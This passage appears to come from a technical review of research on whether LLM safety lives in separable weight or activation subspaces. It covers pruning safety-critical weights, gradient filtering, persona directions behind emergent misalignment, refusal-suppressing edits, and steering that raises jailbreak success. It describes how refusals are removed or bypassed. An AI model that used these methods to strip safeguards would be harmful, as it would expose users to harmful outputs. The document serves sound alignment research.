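There is almost always a direction that, to first order, changes refusal and leaves other measured abilities unchanged. Let g_s be the gradient of the refusal score on some prompt, and let g₁ to g_n be the gradients of n other scores, such as those for n maths answers. Subtracting from g_s the part that a combination of the other gradients can reproduce leaves a vector at right angles to all of them, so a small step along it changes refusal but none of the other scores. The method fails only if this vector is zero, as in the two-weight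 model where refusal and coding both depended on w₁ + w₂. That is very unlikely in a model with 7 billion weights and a few thousand test questions.

This argument does not show that safety has its own subspace, because such a direction would be fitted to one list of questions. On a new question, or after a larger step, it might change coding as much as any other direction does. Separating safety from other abilities is useful only if the separation holds for prompts and abilities not used to choose the direction, and for changes large enough to matter.

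Some researchers choose directions by their effect instead of their size. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) defines the sensitive subspace using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small weight change alters the model's output probabilities. A small movement along the matrix's leading directions does the most damage to an aligned skill. This is a better way to find weights on which safety depends, but writing a grammatical sentence may depend on the same directions, so one would still have to test whether they affect only safety.

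*LoX* (2025) is compatible with the results of Ponkshe and colleagues, though its evidence is easy to mistake for a contradiction. The method finds the smallest number of dominant rank-1 changes in the alignment delta that gives nearly the same resistance to harmful requests as the whole delta, then adds those changes a second time to make safety more robust. The results are compatible because a few dominant changes can be enough to produce safety and still serve many other purposes.

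### Safety-critical regions

The year before Ponkshe and colleagues published, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that safety depends on a small part of the model. They scored the weights of Llama-2's chat models for their importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary instructions, then excluded the weights that mattered to both. This left about 3% of the weights as critical to safety. A similar analysis of directions left about 2.5% of the ranks.

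Removing either region made the model comply with most harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Guessing would score about 38%, because three of the tests offer two choices and three offer four. A fall from 58% to 50% would therefore remove about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing, although some removals lowered accuracy much less.

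When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, without first setting aside the shared ones, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. This agrees with the results of Ponkshe and colleagues: the most important weights for safety were also essential for everything else. The two groups disagree only about what is left after subtracting the shared part, which Ponkshe and colleagues did not try to do.

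Even a fairly specific region may be of little use for protecting safety. Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights before fine-tuning the model on ordinary instructions. After 100 examples, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests, whether they had frozen none of its weights or nearly half. Freezing helped only when they used 10 examples and froze more than half of the weights. They suggest that training creates new ways around the original safety mechanism. If so, training can remove refusals without changing the weights they currently depend on, and a safety subspace would have to cover both those weights and the other changes that remove refusals to be a good defence.

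In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) asked whether such regions are stable. They proposed that a real safety region should meet three conditions: changing it affects safety behaviour, the change leaves other abilities intact, and different sets of harmful requests lead to the same region. Earlier work had mostly tested the first two. Li, Su and colleagues tested the third by applying each of four methods for finding regions, including the one from Wei and colleagues, to ten sets of requests.

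They measured agreement as the number of weights found in all ten regions divided by the number found in at least one. For most methods and models, the value was between 0.28 and 0.72. Removing the parts that also matter for ordinary requests lowered it to between 0.14 and 0.37 for the methods that score individual weights or neurons. A method based on adapters did much worse, and they could not reproduce the results of a method that looks for safety in whole layers. They conclude that current methods do not identify a stable region, and that one may not exist.

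The measure is stricter than it looks because a weight must appear in all ten regions to count as shared. Suppose each region contains 100 weights, 80 common to all ten regions and 20 unique to that region. The regions then share 80 weights out of 280 in total, a score of only 0.29. Regions with a score that low could therefore still have most of their weights in common, whereas ten small regions chosen at random would share almost none. The results rule out a region with sharp and stable boundaries, but they are consistent with a stable centre surrounded by weights that vary with the data.

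Some of this variation follows the subject of the requests. Li, Su and colleagues used a separate set of requests for each kind of harm, such as cybercrime or drugs. The method from Wei and colleagues found more similar regions for more similar subjects, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. Part of each region may therefore contain knowledge about the subject rather than a general disposition to refuse. The correlations were weak, from 0.12 to 0.28, for another method that scores whole rows and columns of weights.

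### Protecting safety gradients during training

Gradients provide the strongest evidence against a fixed trade-off between safety and skill. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety gradient, which is the change in weights that would make refusals more likely, with the gradients for maths and code. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ten output patterns accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's energy, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code. The safety gradient also tended to point partly against the other two, which may explain why harmless training can weaken safety.

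Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning, works as follows at each training step:

1. Compute the gradient for the user's task from a batch of 64 examples.
2. Compute the safety gradient from one refusal, which is always the reply to a question about bypassing safety checks.
3. If the task update would make that refusal less likely, find about ten dominant output patterns of the safety gradient and remove them from the update. Otherwise leave the update unchanged.

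They measured how often the models answered harmful requests. Each cell lists the value before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with their method:

| Model and task | Harmful requests answered | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, maths | 1.5%, 7.6%, 0.0% | 76.7%, 84.9%, 84.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, code | 1.5%, 28.5%, 0.0% | 0.264, 0.983, 0.980 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 23.6%, 29.4%, 1.8% | 28.5%, 51.5%, 51.5% |
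| Mistral 7B, code | 23.6%, 34.5%, 4.2% | 0.128, 0.856, 0.851 |

The models learned almost as much as before and became safer, so learning maths and code did not depend on the components that the method removed. Even when the researchers trained Llama only on harmful examples with this method, it answered 1.9% of harmful requests, compared with 95.5% after ordinary training. Filtering can therefore improve safety without a proportional loss of skill. Ponkshe and colleagues had inferred that it could not, which may be true of the subspaces they tested.

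*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports a similar result for another filter, a projector meant to prevent harmful shifts in the model's activations. Without it, the model's harmful score rose from 3.6% to 52.0%, while task accuracy barely changed (28.0% to 28.6%).

But the gradient results don't quite establish a safety subspace either. Mistral ended up far safer than it was before fine-tuning, and blocking harmful updates can preserve a model's safety but can't by itself improve it. The method leaves updates unchanged when they make the refusal more likely, so training probably accumulates those updates while the method blocks the opposing ones. This could also make the model refuse harmless requests, which the researchers' main measures of safety and skill don't cover.

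The safety gradient may also have low rank because refusals are short and many use nearly the same words. For a single example, the rank of a weight matrix's gradient can't exceed the number of tokens, so a short refusal has a low-rank gradient whatever its subject. Worked maths solutions are longer and more varied. Zhang and colleagues found that the main directions from one refusal had an overlap of more than 0.8 with those from a full batch, and *Safety at One Shot* (2026) similarly reports that different refusals push the model in almost the same direction. Both results could reflect saying "Sorry, I can't help" rather than recognising harm. Harmless examples with equally short and repetitive answers would be a useful control.

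Finally, the method computes a new subspace at every step where it finds a conflict. At each point in training, a few directions may matter for refusals and hardly matter for maths, but these directions may change as the weights change. A fixed subspace taken from the original alignment delta would then miss them. This explanation would reconcile the two sets of results, although neither paper tests it.

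### What would establish a separable safety subspace

Some researchers think the problem lies in how the model's activations are represented. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper proves that a safety subspace can be recovered from these features with arbitrarily small error, while searching the original activations always leaves some error. The proof assumes that a set of safety features exists, so it explains how earlier searches could have missed a safety subspace but doesn't show that one exists.

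*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety and general learning are entangled in the original weights, and looks for new coordinates that separate them. If the new coordinates are only a rotation of the old ones, they can't create a linear subspace that wasn't there before. They could still make an existing subspace easier to protect by representing directions that mix thousands of weights as single coordinates, which a developer can freeze.

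For Llama-2 7B, keeping only the part of each delta inside an ideal safety subspace would leave the harmful model with its full harm score of 3.41 and the maths model at its original accuracy of 20%. Removing that part would return the harm score to 1.74 and leave maths accuracy at 30%. A random subspace of the same size that kept the same energy should produce neither result.

That result would have to hold under several further conditions:

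- Researchers should fix the subspace before the test, and find substantially the same one from different kinds of harmful request.
- The useful tasks should include some that resemble harmful ones, such as medicine and computer security.
- Moving along the subspace should change refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless requests that look similar.
- The subspace should still control safety after further training, which is where freezing the safety-critical weights failed.

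Zhang and colleagues come closest on the removal test, at least for maths and code. Using the same overlap score to compare their safety subspace at the start and end of training would show whether they protected one subspace throughout or a different one at each step.

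## Directions in activations and directions in weights

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues linked refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. Ponkshe and colleagues later found no subspace of the weights that is specific to safety, but they accepted that some activation directions can control refusals. The two findings are compatible, because we cannot infer from a direction in the activations which direction in the weights, if any, controls the same behaviour.

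*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in their activations. If they do, one can strengthen a concept by adding its direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. The hypothesis may not hold for every concept, and the paper relies only on the weaker claim that activations are linear enough for steering to work. Both claims concern the activations that one fixed set of weights produces, and leave open how those activations shift when the weights change.

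### From a weight change to an activation shift

Let h(x; θ) be the activations at some layer when a model with weights θ processes prompt x. For a small weight change δ,

h(x; θ + δ) − h(x; θ) ≈ J(x)δ

The Jacobian matrix J(x) lists how fast each activation changes as each weight changes. It is the first-order term from the earlier expansion, with one row for each activation instead of one row for a single output.

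J(x) depends on the prompt, so the same weight change can shift the activations differently on each prompt. It also has far more columns than rows, so many different weight changes cause the same shift on any one prompt.

A very small layer shows both effects. Suppose it has two inputs, and one of its outputs measures how warmly the model is writing. Prompt A gives the inputs (1, 0) and prompt B gives (0, 1).

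| Change to the two weights behind the warmth output | Shift on prompt A | Shift on prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

All three changes act along the same activation direction, and a test on prompt A alone would not distinguish them. Safety training needs a change that depends on the prompt, as (1, 0) and (1, −1) do, so that the model refuses harmful requests more often but harmless ones no more often.

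One can translate an activation direction u into a weight direction for a prompt x by computing J(x)ᵀu, the direction in weight space that moves the activations along u fastest. Nadaf calls this the functional pullback. The weight direction generally differs from prompt to prompt.

A simpler method, which Nadaf calls the naive lift, relies on some weight tables adding their output directly to the activations. It treats u as a direction in that output and edits the part of the output that lies along u. This misses indirect effects. Suppose the activations have two components, and the second represents a harmful persona. A weight change in one layer adds 1 to the first component only, but the next layer's original weights copy the first component into the second. The persona component then rises by 1, even though the weight change added nothing to it directly.

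Nonlinear steps inside a layer can also change the direction of a shift. If a weight change shifts two units by (1, −1), the shift is at right angles to (1, 1). But if the second unit is inactive and passes nothing on, the shift becomes (1, 0), and 71% of its length lies along (1, 1). *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) gives a mathematical bound that includes this kind of leakage. By that bound, keeping an update small, or away from the main directions of the weights, does not ensure that its activation shift avoids the main directions of the activations.

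### What fine-tuning and steering can each express

In its simplest form, steering adds the same vector to a model's activations on every prompt. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats this as a change to a bias, a constant that a layer adds after multiplying by its weights. Fine-tuning can change the weights as well, so the shift it causes depends on the input.

Some steering methods also depend on the input, because they train a small function to compute the shift from the current activations. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare such methods with fine-tuning. They examine the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a part of each layer that computes a list of intermediate values m from its input h, then multiplies m by an output table W_d:

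MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. To first order, steering h and fine-tuning W_g and W_u change m in similar ways. Fine-tuning W_d adds another term, (ΔW_d)m, which changes how the MLP turns m into its output. Steering before the MLP has no corresponding term, but steering after the MLP can imitate the effect.

Even then, the two methods differ. A layer adds the MLP's output F(x) to the MLP's input x, so the result is x + F(x). Adila and colleagues show that if fine-tuning changes only the output table, it can alter F(x) but not x, while steering the sum has to alter both together. They illustrate this with F(x) = max(x, 0), and two inputs are enough to see the difference:

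| Method | Output for x = 2 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | −1 |
| Fine-tuning: x + aF(x) | 2 + 2a | −1 |
| Steering: b(x + F(x)) | 4b | −b |
| Both: b(x + aF(x)) | b(2 + 2a) | −b |

Fine-tuning with a = 0 halves the first output and leaves the second unchanged. Steering can't do this, because b would have to be 0.5 for the first input and 1 for the second. But steering with b = 2 doubles both outputs, which fine-tuning can't do because no value of a changes the second output.

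Real models are less restricted than this example. Fine-tuning can change F itself, and x and F(x) may lie in different directions, which would let steering treat them separately. In experiments by Adila and colleagues, input-dependent steering after each block came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. Combining the two methods beat the better of the two by up to 3.8%.

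### How long a direction stays useful

The Jacobian relation holds only for small changes, and J(x) itself changes as training moves the weights. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) tested the relation on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They took one gradient step on true and false statements and computed the resulting activation shift. They compared this shift with a separately built steering vector, the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The cosine similarity was about 0.58 in the late layers, so the steering vector accounted for about a third of the shift's squared length. They describe these results as preliminary.

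Over a longer period, the useful weight directions changed considerably. The researchers trained a transformer with about 500,000 weights on four tasks involving strings of digits. They then trained it on one task until it forgot another, and retrained it on all four. Within 100 steps of retraining, the overlap between a task's current gradient subspace and its initial one fell from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17. When they confined retraining to the initial subspace, the model answered 10% of the forgotten problems correctly, compared with 30% after ordinary retraining.

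They found a similar pattern in adapters for GPT-2 and a smaller version of it. The initial gradient subspace contained about 15% of the squared length of the full weight change, while the directions of the first ten steps contained about 77%. This makes it more plausible that Zhang and colleagues, who recomputed their safety subspace during training, protected different directions at different times. But these models are small and the tasks are simple, and in Qwen-7B the gradients looked no more low-rank than random vectors, so the pattern may not hold in larger models.

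### Finding a persona before harmful training

Nadaf compared activation and weight directions for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training models on insecure code. They found that it mostly disappears if the same code comes with the explanation that it is for a security course. One interpretation is that the model learns what kind of author would write such code and then behaves like that author on other subjects.

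To find a representation of the author, Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning:

1. The model answers a question under neutral instructions.
2. The model reads its answer twice, once after a prompt that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the writer as careful.
3. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a difference that comes from the description of the writer, since the answer is identical both times.
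4. Twelve such pairs in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) give a subspace of four main directions per domain.

The persona subspaces for different domains had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. Subspaces for writing style overlapped more across domains, at 0.801. Only 18% of the shared persona subspace lay within the shared style subspace, so the two are mostly distinct, which suggests that the persona is more than a style.

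### Blocking the persona in activations and in weights

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model to give risky financial advice. In some runs, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations at three middle layers on every training pass, and in others, from the weight gradients. During testing, the model ran without either intervention, and a second model graded its answers.

| What training removed | Misaligned answers | Narrow task learned |
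|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace, from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace, from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Nothing, with fewer kinds of weights trained | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Persona subspace, from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Everything except the persona subspace, from the weight gradient | 11.5% | 50.7% |

The first three runs trained seven kinds of weight matrix and the last three trained only two, so each intervention has to be compared with its own control.

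The two-component example probably explains the difference. The gradient filter stops the updates from writing along the persona directions, but the updates can still change the inputs to other weights that write along them. Removing the subspace from the activations blocks all of these routes at the layers involved. Updates confined to the persona directions still produced misalignment, though less than half the usual amount (last row), so these directions in the weights have some influence.

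It is harder to tell what the activation method removed, because the model also failed to learn the narrow task of acting as a reckless financial adviser. That task may be part of the same disposition as the broad misalignment. Nadaf also used the same alignment grades to measure both, so anything that makes every answer more aligned lowers both scores. The method may have prevented misalignment, or it may have stopped the model from representing a bad character at all.

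Another weakness is that the random control matched the number of directions removed, but not how strongly the model uses them. A random set of four directions accounts for only about 0.08% of the activations' squared length, while the persona subspace accounts for much more. Removing four unrelated but heavily used directions would have been a stricter control.

Two further tests are evidence that the persona directions help cause misalignment. Adding the main direction to the original model's activations raised misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% as the strength of the addition increased, while a random vector of the same length had no effect. Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned reduced misaligned answers from 27.9% to 17.7%. Most of the misalignment remained, either because it no longer depended entirely on the subspace or because removal at that stage is a weaker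 intervention.

Pushing activations away from a persona during training can strengthen the persona. Nadaf cites an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt (2026) did this to a 7-billion-weight model, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the push. If so, the weights learned a shift towards the persona, which remained when the push stopped.

### Editing the weights afterwards

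Nadaf also tried three ways of removing the persona by editing weights after training, and all three failed.

One edit removed a direction for misalignment, after excluding the part the model also uses to portray bad characters on request. The model's preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.23 nats (natural-log units of probability), but its ability to portray bad characters fell by 0.46 nats. The difference could be due to chance, and it provides no evidence that the edit targeted misalignment specifically.

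Another edit subtracted the persona component from three published adapters that cause misalignment, but this did not reduce the misalignment. The component held only 0.3% of the squared norm of the weight change. A random subspace with the same number of output directions would hold about 0.2%, so the weight changes were hardly concentrated in the persona directions.

The third edit removed the persona subspace from the output of six weight tables in the original model. Nadaf then added the main persona direction to the activations at increasing strengths, and the preference for misaligned answers began to rise at the same strength as before the edit. This is not very surprising, because adding a direction to the activations bypasses the edited tables, and the edit did not change how later layers respond. A new search for the persona in the edited model was more informative. It found about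 97% of the persona inside the subspace that the edit had cleared, where tables in the other layers could still write.

All three edits used the naive lift, and Nadaf did not compute the functional pullback, so the edits' failure does not show that every weight edit would fail. A different set of weight directions, based on the changes made by three harmful adapters, had more effect. Eight such directions accounted for 17% of the squared output-side length of a new harmful fine-tune, about 100 times the amount expected by chance.

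Blocking those eight directions during training reduced the preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions. But the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model lost much of its ability to portray bad characters. Nadaf did not measure how much these weight directions overlap with the persona subspace in the activations.

The study is a single-author preprint and covers one model with 14 billion weights. Its findings may not generalise far, since Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), whom Nadaf cites, report that emergent misalignment is largely absent across open models.

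### Adding four harmful adapters

Nadaf also tested whether merging harmful adapters has the same effect as training one model on all of their data. The merge added the full deltas of four adapters, trained separately on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For comparison, a fifth adapter was trained on all four domains together, using the same total amount of data.

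The main measure was the average log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The full margin subtracts the log-probability of aligned answers to the same questions. The table shows how much each quantity rose from its value in the original model, in nats:

| | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Full margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge of four adapters | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
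| One adapter trained on all four domains | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.3 |
| Joint training minus merge | +12.6 | +21.8 | −9.2 |

Joint training therefore looks more harmful than merging on the main measure but less harmful on the full margin. It made the misaligned answers more likely, but raised the likelihood of the aligned answers even more.

Nadaf chose the main measure before running the experiment, which guards against picking whichever result looks better. But the full margin compares two sets of answers from the same misaligned models, so a general shift towards those models' writing style should largely cancel in the subtraction. The main measure does not cancel this shift. Training on harmless data from four domains raised it by 115.2 nats, almost exactly as much as the harmful merge did, so most of the rise from the merge probably has little to do with misalignment.

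The +12.6 compares the merge with joint training, so it isn't a cross-term either. A cross-term compares the merge with the sum of the four adapters' separate effects. Separately, the adapters raised the main measure by 108.6, 117.9, 122.8 and 122.9 nats, which sum to 472.2. The merge raised it by 115.6, so the cross-term is about −357 nats.

Saturation probably explains much of this. Each adapter had almost the same effect when trained on four times as much data, and a log-probability can't rise above zero. But saturation alone would not make the merge weaker than three of the four adapters it contains, so the adapters probably also interfere with one another.

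Grading the models' written answers did not show whether bad data does more harm when it is spread over more domains. The model trained on four domains gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on one, but the difference could be due to chance. A model trained on only code and finance gave misaligned answers 41.0% of the time.

### The safety cost of steering a trait

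Steering can weaken safety even when its target is something else, much as the trait adapters changed refusals. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They then measured how often jailbreaks obtained an unsafe answer, averaged over the traits and several kinds of attack:

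| Model | No steering | Trait steering | Refusal direction removed from the steering vector | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Some effects were much larger than the averages. For Llama, the worst-case success rate was 51.2% with steering and 4.7% without it.

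Removing the known refusal direction from the trait vector only partly repaired the damage, which suggests that overlap between the two was not the only cause. Li and Kasneci instead trained a new direction to remove from the vector, aiming to restore refusals of harmful requests while preserving the trait and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. The correction also worked on types of attack not used in training.

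They conclude that the part of a steering vector that damages safety can be separated from the part that produces the trait. The corrected vectors made the two Qwen models safer than they were without any steering, which suggests a further explanation. Removing a component r from a vector is the same as adding a multiple of −r, so the correction may work partly by pushing the models towards refusal. Their training method encourages this, since it keeps favouring stronger refusals after refusal has returned to its original level.

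Even if the damaging part can be separated in the activations, the same correction would not automatically repair a trait adapter. Repairing the adapter would first require translating r into a weight change, and the right translation depends on the prompt.

### Training can restore a behaviour without reversing the edit

Some forms of steering can be written permanently into a model's weights. A weight matrix's output depends on its input, so it can amplify or reduce something already present in the activations, but it can't add a fixed amount on every prompt without a bias term.

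In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits last. They edited five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights to suppress refusals or to shorten answers. They then trained the models further, either on example answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals, or by reinforcement learning, with a separate model scoring the answers.

Suppressing refusals reduced the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%, and subsequent training on example answers raised it to 61%. On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect. It lost 2% under reinforcement learning, but the two kinds of training used different data and settings, so we can't tell from these results which method preserves edits better. The edit for shorter answers lost 27% of its effect after training on example answers and none after reinforcement learning. The researchers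 suggest that an edit weakens more when the training data oppose it, since their data contained refusals but few examples that encouraged long answers.

Training left the edits themselves almost intact, restoring on average only 0.4% of what they had changed along the steering direction. It changed the weights more along that direction than along random ones, but these changes were almost at right angles to the original pattern (cosine similarity 0.071), so they did little to restore it.

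The Jacobian relation makes this possible, because many different weight changes can cause the same activation shift. The models may also have started refusing through different activations. Glass and colleagues did not identify the mechanism or test whether the original steering direction still controlled refusals. Wei and colleagues found the reverse, with refusals disappearing even though the safety-critical weights stayed frozen. Developers who write a safety improvement into a model's weights therefore need to test the model's behaviour again after further training, because the weight edit can remain after the improvement is lost.

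## Measuring the interaction between two weight changes

Nadaf's cross-term for the merge of four harmful adapters covered only a fixed list of answers. Zhu and colleagues measured the cross-term for pairs of deltas, using the probabilities a model gives to every possible next token. They found that deltas for code and safety usually interact more than deltas for code and maths, but the difference depends heavily on the prompt, including its formatting.

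### How the interaction ratio works

They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on 3,000 examples per task. The first four tasks were school maths, code, general instructions and safety. They trained each adapter three times with different random seeds, then measured each pair of deltas as follows:

1. Add the two deltas to the base with coefficients α and β, each set to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.2. This gives a grid of 49 models, of which 36 contain both deltas. The other 13 are the base and the models with one delta alone.
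2. Give every model the same 60 prompts and record its logits for the first token of the answer.
3. For each of the 36 merges, predict the logits it would have if the deltas did not interact: the first delta alone, plus the second alone, minus the base.
4. Turn the actual and predicted logits into probabilities and measure how far apart they are. This distance is the interaction.
5. Measure how far the merged model's probabilities are from the base model's. This is the total movement.
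6. Average each quantity over the prompts and the 36 merges, then divide the average interaction by the average movement.

The result is the interaction ratio, R:

R = mean JSD(merge, additive prediction) / mean JSD(merge, base)

The prediction in step 3 uses each delta at the coefficient it has in the merge. If a delta has twice as much effect at 1.2 as at 1.0, the prediction already includes that, so R does not count one delta's nonlinear response as an interaction.

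The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two sets of probabilities are. Suppose someone flips a coin to choose between two models and shows you one token from the chosen model. The JSD is how much seeing that token reduces your uncertainty, on average, about which model produced it. It is zero if the models give every token the same probability, and its maximum is 0.693, when they never produce the same token.

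For a small example, suppose an answer can begin only with "def" (which starts a Python function), "Sure" or "Sorry", and that the models have these logits:

| | "def" | "Sure" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Code delta alone | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety delta alone | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Additive prediction | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Merged model | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The additive prediction gives "def" a probability of 71% and "Sorry" 26%, while the merged model swaps these probabilities. The JSD is 0.107 between the merge and the prediction and 0.202 between the merge and the base, so their ratio, R, is 53%. Most real values of R are between 2% and 15%.

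For small differences, the JSD grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so R is not the share of a merge's effect that comes from the interaction. An R of 8.5% corresponds to a cross-term about 29% as large as the total change (√0.085 ≈ 0.29), and an R of 2.5% to one about 16% as large.

### Matching the norms

A short delta can look additive because it hardly changes the model, and dividing by the total movement only partly corrects for this. To leading order, halving both deltas divides the cross-term in the logits by four and the total change by two. The JSD scales with the square of these differences, so the interaction falls to a sixteenth, the movement falls to a quarter, and their ratio, R, also falls to a quarter.

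Zhu and colleagues therefore rescaled every delta to the median norm of its set, which keeps the directions and makes the lengths equal. The rescaled deltas are not the ones training produced, so R describes a slightly artificial merge, but the rescaling made little difference to the main comparison. On one set of public coding prompts, R was 8.1 percentage points higher for code and safety than for code and maths at the original norms, and 6.9 points higher at equal norms.

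### Code with safety and code with maths

Both pairs contain the same code adapter, so a difference in R must come from the other adapter. The table shows the two quantities used to calculate each ratio for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Prompts | Pair | Interaction | Total movement | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code + maths | 0.0035 | 0.140 | 2.5% |
| Code | Code + safety | 0.0166 | 0.197 | 8.5% |
| Instructions | Code + maths | 0.0011 | 0.063 | 1.7% |
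| Instructions | Code + safety | 0.0163 | 0.175 | 9.3% |
| Safety | Code + maths | 0.0020 | 0.047 | 4.2% |
| Safety | Code + safety | 0.0192 | 0.310 | 6.2% |
| Maths | Code + maths | 0.0023 | 0.081 | 2.9% |
| Maths | Code + safety | 0.0055 | 0.186 | 3.0% |

The deltas for code and safety interacted more than the other pair on every type of prompt. R was higher for code and safety by 6.0 percentage points on code prompts and 7.6 on instruction prompts, but only by 0.1 on maths prompts. On maths prompts, their interaction was 2.4 times as large as the other pair's, but their total movement was also 2.3 times as large, so the ratio was almost the same.

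The researchers first found this difference while exploring the 1.5B model. They committed to the same comparison before running it on other models, so the other columns of the next table are stronger evidence than the 1.5B column. Each number is R for code and safety minus R for code and maths, in percentage points.

| Prompts | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 0.5B, full fine-tuning | Llama-3.1 8B |
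|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.2 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Instructions | 5.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Safety | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | – | – |
| Maths | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | – | – |

On code and instruction prompts, the difference was positive for all three seeds in every model, and every 95% interval excluded zero. It was smaller with full fine-tuning but did not disappear, so the low rank of the adapters did not create it. On the same prompts, the difference was largest in the 7B model, although it should shrink in larger models if the deltas interacted only because a small model has too little room for both skills.

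### What a high ratio means

To give R a scale, Zhu and colleagues paired the code deltas with random directions of the same norm. These pairs were almost perfectly additive, with R between 0.1% and 0.5%. The researchers also paired two code deltas from different training runs. They expected R to be near the bottom of the scale, but on code prompts it was 9.3%, higher than the 8.5% for code and safety.

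Two runs on the same task push the model towards the same answers, so their combined effect may be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose each delta alone raises the logit of "def" by 4, but both together raise it by only 5. Adding the separate effects gives 8, and the shortfall of 3 counts as interaction in R even though the tasks are identical. A high R can therefore come from redundancy as well as conflict, and the ratio for code and safety does not show which is responsible.

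The researchers say that R is higher when two tasks are more closely related, but they do not measure relatedness separately, and it is not obvious that code is closer to safety than to maths.

*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) defines interference differently, as the variance between the deltas at each weight, so two identical deltas have no interference. Adding them is the same as doubling the coefficient of one, so R would be high if this did not double the effect on the logits.

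### Predicting pairs before training them

Before the adapters existed, the researchers also tried to predict which pairs would interact most. They chose two new tasks, summarising news and translating English into French. For each task, they predicted a high R when paired with safety or instructions, a low R with maths, and a value in between with code. Matching each of the four pairs predicted to be high with each of the two predicted to be low gives eight comparisons.

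After the new adapters were trained, the average of R over six types of prompt ranged from 9.4% to 16.6% for the high pairs and was 6.1% and 8.5% for the low pairs, so all eight comparisons came out as predicted.

The eight comparisons involve only six pairs of tasks, and the pairs share adapters, so the chance of getting them all right is not the 1 in 256 it would be for independent coin flips. The researchers therefore counted the ways to assign the four original tasks to the predicted levels (two high, one middle and one low). There are 12, and only the assignment they had chosen gets all eight comparisons right. This gives an exact p-value of 1/12, or 0.083, the lowest that the design could produce.

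The accuracy of the predictions also depended on the prompts. They were right in all eight comparisons on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but in only six on translation prompts, four on code prompts and three on maths prompts. On code prompts, the maths and summarisation pair had an R of 6.3%, higher than any of the four high pairs. The predictions were also less accurate when comparing the high pairs with the middle ones, with only five of eight correct.

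The results for the instruction adapter make it less likely that the interaction is specific to safety. When paired with summarisation, the instruction adapter had an R of 11.0% and the safety adapter 9.4%. When paired with translation, the instruction adapter had an R of 10.4% and the safety adapter 16.6%. Both adapters learned from general written replies, so how those replies begin may matter as much as their subject.

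### The effect of prompt format

During training, every request appeared inside the Alpaca template, fixed text that introduces the request as an instruction and marks where the response should begin. To test whether the template matters, Zhu and colleagues gave the merged models 60 public coding prompts in three formats. With no template, R was 6.9 percentage points higher for code and safety than for code and maths. The difference was 0.3 points in the Alpaca template and 12.5 points (95% interval 7.7 to 20.9) in ChatML, Qwen's own chat format, which the adapters were not trained on.

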